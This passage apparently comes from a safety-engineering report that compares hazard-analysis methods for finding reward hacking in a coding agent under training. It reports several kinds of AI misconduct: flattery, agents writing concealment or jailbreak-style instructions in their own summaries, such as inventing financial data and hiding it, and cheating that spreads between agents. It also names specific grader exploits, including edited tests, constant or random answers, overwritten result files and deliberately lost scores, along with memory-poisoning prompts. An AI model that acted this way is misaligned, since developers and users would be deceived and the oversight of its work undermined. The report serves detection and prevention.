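OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the automated tests looked good. A trial with a small group of users also went well, but it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of information the new reward used, so it was likely to share the reward's error. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. It has since said it will add one and will let concerns like those testers' block a release even when the test results look good.

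Cursor's Composer provides two more cases from deployment, the invalid tool calls and the excessive clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues also report benefits from training on live use. In a comparison on real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. They don't say whether those measures also contribute to the reward. If they do, the improvement partly shows only that training raised the reward it was meant to raise.

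Live users will expose cheating only if it annoys them, so deployment may not reveal it as Jackson and colleagues expect. In OpenAI's trial, users liked the flattering model, so they had no reason to report it.

### Instructions in an agent's memory

The clearest real-world attacks on observations are prompts that Microsoft found behind "summarise" buttons, which tell an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. All the cases involved real businesses rather than criminals, and some used free tools marketed as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". In a demonstration with an invented website, one click added the site to an assistant's saved memories. Microsoft didn't measure how many users' assistants had stored such an entry or given different advice as a result.

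Microsoft (2026) warned in June that false memories planted in an agent can still affect it when the original source is gone and the user is less alert. Its defences cover how a system stores memories, retrieves them and passes them to the model, as well as what users can see and delete. Inspecting only new web pages would miss a false memory that the agent saved weeks earlier.

Agents have also put bad instructions in their own notes. When a long task fills a model's context window, the model writes a summary and continues from that. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes two problems that OpenAI disclosed in September, both of which occurred during training, not in products.

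In one training run, OpenAI found 27 summaries containing unrelated, jailbreak-style instructions. Most of the described examples had little effect. But one summary, written during a literature review, added a rule that the answer must be under 30 words with no tools or citations. The model obeyed, gave a 23-word refusal and was marked wrong. The model had nothing to gain from the rule, so adding it looks more like a fault than a strategy. OpenAI suspects that difficulty in ending summaries contributed.

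An agent building a financial model couldn't find the historical data it needed, so in its summary it proposed inventing plausible figures and not mentioning this unless the user asked. OpenAI's monitoring flagged instructions to conceal things in 2.15 percent of summaries during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent during the training of the later GPT-6 Astra.

The note in the financial case was accurate about the missing data, so it didn't mislead the agent that read it, but the person who received the finished model would have been misled. This fits the earlier analysis with causal influence diagrams, in which an agent gains nothing by deceiving its own later decisions but may gain by deceiving whoever scores the work.

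### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's observations often include other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

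Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Reading the record could lead agents to cheat by suggesting that cheating was allowed or by showing them how, and Vaid found evidence of both. Of 68 lone agents who read a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, although nothing showed them how. By comparison, 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't get that sentence cheated. In another experiment, lone agents saw a working cheat with no indication of where it came from, and the number who cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

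Catching a cheat doesn't undo its effect on agents who have seen it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Removing rejected work from the record would be safer than labeling it.

Honest warnings reduced cheating more. One cheater in a team led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 with one warning about the faulty test and to 2 with two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted in the record, and 82 percent of agents still cheated after reading one.

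Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and nothing was marked as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Cheating did not always carry over to the next problem. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Every task contained a faulty test that honest code could not pass, so these rates are weak evidence about teams whose tests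 are sound.

Agents have also picked up cheating from examples, without any training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) examines teams in which one agent has learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Other agents received its passing code from different tasks as examples. Given ten examples from one such cheating agent, Claude Opus 4.7 produced cheating code 85 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1 percent. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied cheats readily, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Evidently, a model's resistance to one kind of cheating doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another, and developers can't assume that it carries over to the next version.

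Hu and colleagues found that cheating sometimes continued along a chain of agents after the original cheater had left. On hard tasks, one model's cheats came with increasingly persuasive justifications as they passed along the chain. Agents that assigned work to others could also come to favour the cheaters, whose code passed more often. If copies of the example agent worked as a team, one false pass could therefore affect what the other copies read, which copy gets the next ticket, and what the trainer reinforces. Code review let fewer cheats through, but separate reviewers also rejected some correct solutions.

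## The methods compared on the same failures

The recorded cases can be used to check which methods could have helped a team find each failure beforehand. No published trial seems to have run both a hazard method and an incentive analysis on the same AI system. Carlucci and colleagues came close by applying three hazard methods to one coding agent. One of their scenario types is called "incentive misalignment", but it describes people who know the safe action and avoid it because taking it would disadvantage them. Another describes a controller that has learned to prioritize finishing its task over obeying stop signals. Neither covers a false reading that earns the agent more reward. The comparison below therefore applies the methods to the example agent only on paper.

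### Seven failures and five methods

Five of the failures in the table come from the audit by Zarov and colleagues: leaked answers, tests the agent can alter, constant answers, lost scores and failing graders. The poisoned notes come from Microsoft's research. The flattering version of GPT-4o is the closest recorded case to a swayed approval.

"Yes" means a prompt in the method or a path in the diagram already drawn for the example agent leads the analyst to the failure. "Maybe" means the analyst must also add or suspect something. Running the agent means training it and then auditing its work and logs.

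| Failure | Fault tree | HAZOP | STPA | Causal influence diagram | Running the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Maybe: ask how wrong code could pass every test | Yes: "reverse" for source, with information flowing to the agent | Maybe: ask what made every test succeed | Maybe: the answers have value of information, once they have a node | Yes: commands that read the answers |
| Tests the agent can alter | Maybe: analysts often leave out harmful acts | Maybe: "more" gives a false pass, but the team must think of the agent as a cause | Yes: the agent controls files that the test runner uses | Yes: decision → test files → test result → reward | Yes: edits to the tests |
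| Constant answers that score well | Yes: the tests don't exercise the part that is wrong | Maybe: "part of", if the intent is a resolved ticket | Yes: no feedback shows whether the ticket is resolved | Maybe: decision → code → test result, once the code has a node | Yes: many identical scores |
| Approval swayed by the agent's explanation | Maybe: analysts often leave out misleading acts | Maybe: "less" for source, meaning too few independent sources | Yes: correct but misleading feedback | Yes: decision → explanation → approval → reward | Maybe: only if someone rechecks approved changes |
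| Poisoned saved notes | No: the top event is a false reward | Yes: "other than" for value, an order instead of a fact | Maybe: ask how an adversary could alter the notes | No: the agent gains nothing from a false note | Maybe: only if testers plant one |
| Late or lost feedback | No: a late or missing score is not a full reward | Yes: "late" for timing, "no" for value | Yes: missing or delayed feedback | Maybe: a lost score, once it has a node, but not a delay | Yes: timestamps and missing results |
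| Grader that fails by accident | Yes: the runner crashes and logs a pass | Yes: "no" or "more" for value | Yes: a faulty sensor | No: no arrow runs from the decision to the crash | Yes: crash counts |

Every cell benefits from hindsight, because whoever fills in such a table already knows the failures. A "yes" means only that a team could have found the failure. The last column has a further advantage, since Zarov and colleagues found their five failures by running agents. A different analyst might also fill in several cells differently. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other people working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. The prompts in the cells are therefore more informative than the number of "yes" entries in a column.

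### Constant answers

Suppose a ticket asks for a function that rejects impossible dates, and every test supplies an impossible date. A function that rejects all dates earns the test point. The fault tree covers this failure in its branch for tests that don't exercise the faulty part. A HAZOP team would miss the failure if they recorded only the narrow intent that the test result be accurate.

The fault tree works here only because the test reward is all or nothing. Its top event is full reward for an unresolved ticket, which excludes the partial credit that many graders give. One grader, for example, gave partial credit to the interpreters that always printed "error". For such graders, the analyst would need a different top event, such as "a useless change earns more than a small share of the reward".

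The causal influence diagram uses the same path through the code to represent a one-line function and an elaborate table of stored answers, so it doesn't show that an agent is far more likely to stumble on the one-line function during training.

Submitting a function that rejects everything takes a few minutes and shows whether the grader rewards it. Random answers are worth submitting too. In one cryptography environment, the grader multiplied the pass rate on valid cases by the pass rate on invalid ones, so a program that always gave the same answer would score zero. But a program that guesses at random would pass half of each and earn 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the credit. Zarov and colleagues simulated such a program and estimated that it would score about 12,200, eight times as much as a partly finished honest program.

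### Poisoned notes

HAZOP's guide words lead directly to this failure, while STPA depends on the question about adversaries to find it. There is some evidence that STPA can find this kind of attack. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to software that uses a language model to carry out STPA. One control action was taking in a description of the system under study, and the analysis identified the case where a tampered description steers the results. This is a poisoned input rather than a poisoned memory, so it doesn't show that analysts would trace the text into a note and then into a later task.

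The causal influence diagram gives a "no" because it models the wrong decision-maker for this attack. The example agent gains nothing from a false note, but the company that planted the note does. An analyst could draw a second diagram with the company's choice as the decision node and its sales as the utility node:

$$\text{company's choice} \to \text{web page} \to \text{saved note} \to \text{agent's advice} \to \text{sales}$$

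The path shows that the company could have an incentive to control the note. The analyst has to know that somebody outside can influence the notes to draw this path, and HAZOP and STPA are better at revealing that influence.

Ordinary trial runs may never include a poisoned page, so testers have to plant one. They also have to wait long enough for the agent to reread the note while working on another ticket.

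### Late and lost scores

An approval that arrives three days late is easy to find with HAZOP's guide word "late" or STPA's question about mistimed actions. A causal influence diagram has no natural way to show this delay, because its arrows show that one thing affects another but not how long the effect takes.

An agent can gain from a lost score. Many training programs subtract the agent's average score from each new score, so that above-average work becomes more likely and below-average work less likely. If the average is 1.1, a recorded 0 counts as −1.1. If the trainer drops tickets that have no score, a lost score counts as 0, the same as an average result. The agent therefore gains 1.1 points by losing the score on a ticket it can't resolve. An analyst who entered a missing score as 0 in the diagram's utility node would miss this gain. Cursor's Composer learned to exploit a rule of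 this kind by making invalid tool calls.

The recommendation in the HAZOP table for the example agent was to score a missing result as 0, so that the agent gains nothing when a result is lost. But this also punishes honest work whenever a test machine crashes. Zarov and colleagues say that developers can instead retry or drop lost sessions. The right repair depends on whether the agent can cause the loss. A reasonable compromise is to run the same change again on another machine and score it as 0 only if the result repeatedly goes missing.

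### What each kind of method leaves out

Analysts using fault trees, HAZOP or STPA start from something that could go wrong and look for causes. Their analysis therefore includes crashes and delays whether or not anyone gains from them, as well as organisational gaps, such as having nobody responsible for updating the rules on what an agent may access. Incentive diagrams usually leave these problems out because no arrow leads to them from the agent's decision.

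However, incentive diagrams can help a team decide what to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because there is no public data on how often things go wrong or how much harm they do. The developers of the example agent can set priorities without such data by asking which channels the agent can change and how many points each change could earn. This would put a disabled test ahead of a crashed runner.

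The diagrams and worksheets can cover only the routes that someone has thought to include. Zarov and colleagues describe a cricket-betting environment in which the agents' bets won 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for a well-calibrated market. They say this is consistent with the model remembering the results of real matches from its training. If so, the answers leaked through the model's weights, and a team that checked every file and network connection would have missed the leak.

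Applying a method more thoroughly helps only with what is already in the diagram. Tetteh and colleagues' software creates four blank entries for every control action in the diagram, one for each form of unsafe control action. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents it from skipping an entry, but a control action missing from the diagram gets no entries. Qi and colleagues expect most of HAZOP's guide words to work for machine learning, but warn that the guide words might miss some deviations. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique that is guaranteed to find every hazard.

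### From a control structure to a causal diagram

The methods have different gaps, so it makes sense to use them together. A combined procedure could start with STPA's control structure, because it includes people and organisations as well as the agent. Google engineers, writing for USENIX, report that a complete STPA study of a complex system takes a few engineer-weeks. Drawing the control structure for the example agent would probably take a few days, including interviews with the people who run the test machines and the trainer.

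The next step is to redraw the control structure as a causal influence diagram:

| In the control structure | In the causal influence diagram | For the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| The controller whose incentives matter | A decision node for each choice | The agent edits, tests and submits |
| Other controllers | Chance nodes | The user approves or rejects the change |
| A control action by the agent | A causal link from the decision to what it changes | Decision → test files |
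| Feedback to the agent | An information link to its next decision | Test output → next edit |
| Feedback to the developers | A causal link towards the reward | Test result → recorded score |
| "Reinforce this behaviour" | Causal links through the updated weights | Recorded score → weights → next version's behaviour |

In the last row, the recorded score needs both a chance node that affects the weights and a utility node that copies its value, because utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. The next version's behaviour is also a chance node, because the updated weights largely determine it. Drawing each round of training separately removes the loop.

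Engineers have made a similar conversion for ships. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues used STPA results to choose the nodes and arrows of a Bayesian network, a loop-free graph with a table of probabilities for each node. They wanted a ship to estimate during a voyage how likely a hazard was. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* feeds the results of two hazard methods into one network for a ship's software. But a Bayesian network has no decision or utility nodes, so it can't show what an agent would gain.

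*Risk analysis methodology using STPA-based Bayesian network* (Basnet, BahooToroody and colleagues, 2023) studies remote pilotage, in which a pilot guides a ship without boarding it. It groups scenarios with a common cause so that each cause needs only one node. The same technique would help with the example agent's persuasive wrong changes, which the fault tree had to include under both the test point and the approval.

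The probability tables are harder to manage. If a node and its $n$ parents each have $k$ possible states, the table has $k^{n+1}$ entries, so a yes-or-no node needs 16 entries with three parents and 2,048 with ten. Basnet and colleagues show how to reduce 16 entries to 8 by assuming that each cause acts independently. That assumption would be wrong for approval if an explanation is more persuasive when the tests pass. The example agent's developers can avoid the tables by converting only the arrows, since tracing paths doesn't require probabilities. For a system this small, the conversion might take a day.

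### Adding what the agent can reach

Control structures show the actions that designers expect. To find unexpected ones, the analysis team should also list everything the agent has permission to change. Zarov and colleagues did this by assuming that their agents would use any capability available to them. The agents could rewrite almost any file inside their restricted area, including the software that built and ran their programs, so the researchers trusted nothing in that area.

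The example agent can write source code, tests, test settings, installed packages, temporary files, printed text, explanations and saved notes. These eight kinds of material and the six channels make 48 pairs. For each pair, the team asks whether changing the material could alter the channel's output. At five minutes a pair, this takes four hours.

This check would catch a flaw that Zarov and colleagues found, in which a test runner read the reward from a file the agent could create. An analyst would include that file in a control structure only if they knew exactly how the runner worked, but it would appear in a list of files the agent can write to.

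To find leaked answers, a team needs a second list, of everything the agent can read before it submits its work. Giving the secret its own node in the diagram helps the team look for every arrow leading out of it. In the environments that Zarov and colleagues audited, the real fix was available from the version history, from GitHub and, for projects written in Go, from the public service that distributes packages. A diagram with a node for the version history but none for the fix would show only one of these leaks.

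### What the translation loses

Everitt and colleagues suggest that dividing continuous time into small enough steps should make little difference. In principle, this allows a causal influence diagram to include delays, but it quickly becomes unwieldy. To show that the user withdrew the approval 14 updates late, the analyst would need 15 copies of the example agent's nine-node diagram, or 135 nodes. In STPA, the analyst only has to write that the developers reinforced the behaviour too early.

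In a control structure, a missing feedback arrow is a problem to report, such as the developers having no way to learn whether a ticket is resolved, but in a causal influence diagram a missing arrow means only that one thing doesn't directly affect another. The causal influence diagram also makes people's beliefs harder to see, because the developers' mistaken belief that a pass means a resolved ticket becomes part of the rule linking the test result to the reward.

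The incentive analysis also may not fully fit the example agent. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns while it acts, but the example agent's developers collect records of its work and train on them later. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to such training, but leave the details for further work.

The team should therefore keep the control structure and its scenarios alongside the causal influence diagram, and should not discard a scenario just because it has no path to the reward.

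### Tracing the paths and writing scenarios

Once the diagram is complete, a short program can list in seconds every path from the agent's decision to the reward. People then have to decide which paths are acceptable. The developers want the paths that go through the true resolution. The table shows some of the others, with the most reward the agent could gain from each compared with a recorded score of 0. The last row assumes an average score of 1.1 and a trainer that drops tickets without a score.

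| Path from the agent's decision | Largest gain | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared answers in the code → test result | 1 | Score the change with new tests |
| Test settings → test result | 1 | Score it again with a clean copy of the tests |
| File that holds the result → test result | 1 | Compare the log with a run on a separate machine |
| Explanation → approval | 0.5 | Ask users who haven't read the explanation |
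| Code that hangs the runner → no score | 1.1 | Compare missing scores on hard and easy tickets |

A lost score is worth more to the agent than a forged pass, which a developer might not expect. However, the failure with the largest gain isn't necessarily the greatest risk. A misleading explanation earns less, but it requires no technical skill and file permissions can't prevent it.

The team then writes loss scenarios for these paths. Thomas's procedure covers four places in the control loop, so five paths give 20 general scenarios, which is much more manageable than the roughly 250 that Carlucci and colleagues generated with a language model. For example, the agent's code might overwrite the file holding the test result, the runner then reads the file as designed, and the developers reinforce the behaviour. The scenario should also state how the developers could detect this, such as by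 repeating a sample of test runs on another machine. Writing 20 scenarios in this detail might take two people a couple of days.

Language models could help with this step, but people would still have to check the output. Tetteh and colleagues tested models from five vendors, which listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

### Testing with trained agents

The diagram shows what an agent could gain, but the developers still need to find out what their agent does. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* points out that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.

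Tests that take little work should come first. The developers can submit useless changes, crash the runner on purpose, delay an approval and plant a false note. None of these tests requires new training, and most would take a few days to set up. They should cover the accidental failures in the method table as well as the ones that benefit the agent.

Next, the developers train a copy of the agent in a restricted setting and audit the tickets that earned high rewards. The audit has to be large to find rare cheating. If engineers inspect 300 randomly chosen tickets and 1 percent of such tickets involve cheating, the chance that they see at least one case is

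$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

At 20 minutes a ticket, the inspection takes 100 hours. Even if the engineers find nothing, nearly 1 percent of tickets could still involve cheating, and the engineers may fail to recognise some cases they read. Automated searches of the logs can cover far more tickets, as they did for Zarov and colleagues, but they mainly find signs that someone has specified.

Each repair needs another round of training and testing. Senczyszyn and colleagues designed a similar cycle for their drone, with 3 million more training steps at each wind level after the original 20 million. They acknowledge that thorough testing needs a lot of computing power and can still miss rare cases. Training a large language model costs far more per step, so these rounds are likely to be the most expensive part of the procedure.

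If the agent finds an unexpected route, the team should add it to the diagram before choosing a repair, because other routes may start from the same place.

Developers who retrain every few hours can't repeat the whole procedure for each version. They could automatically compare the agent's permissions with the previous list and resubmit the useless changes before each release. They would have reason to redraw the diagram if the agent got a new tool or source of reward, the trainer handled missing scores differently, or the agent's score rose without explanation.
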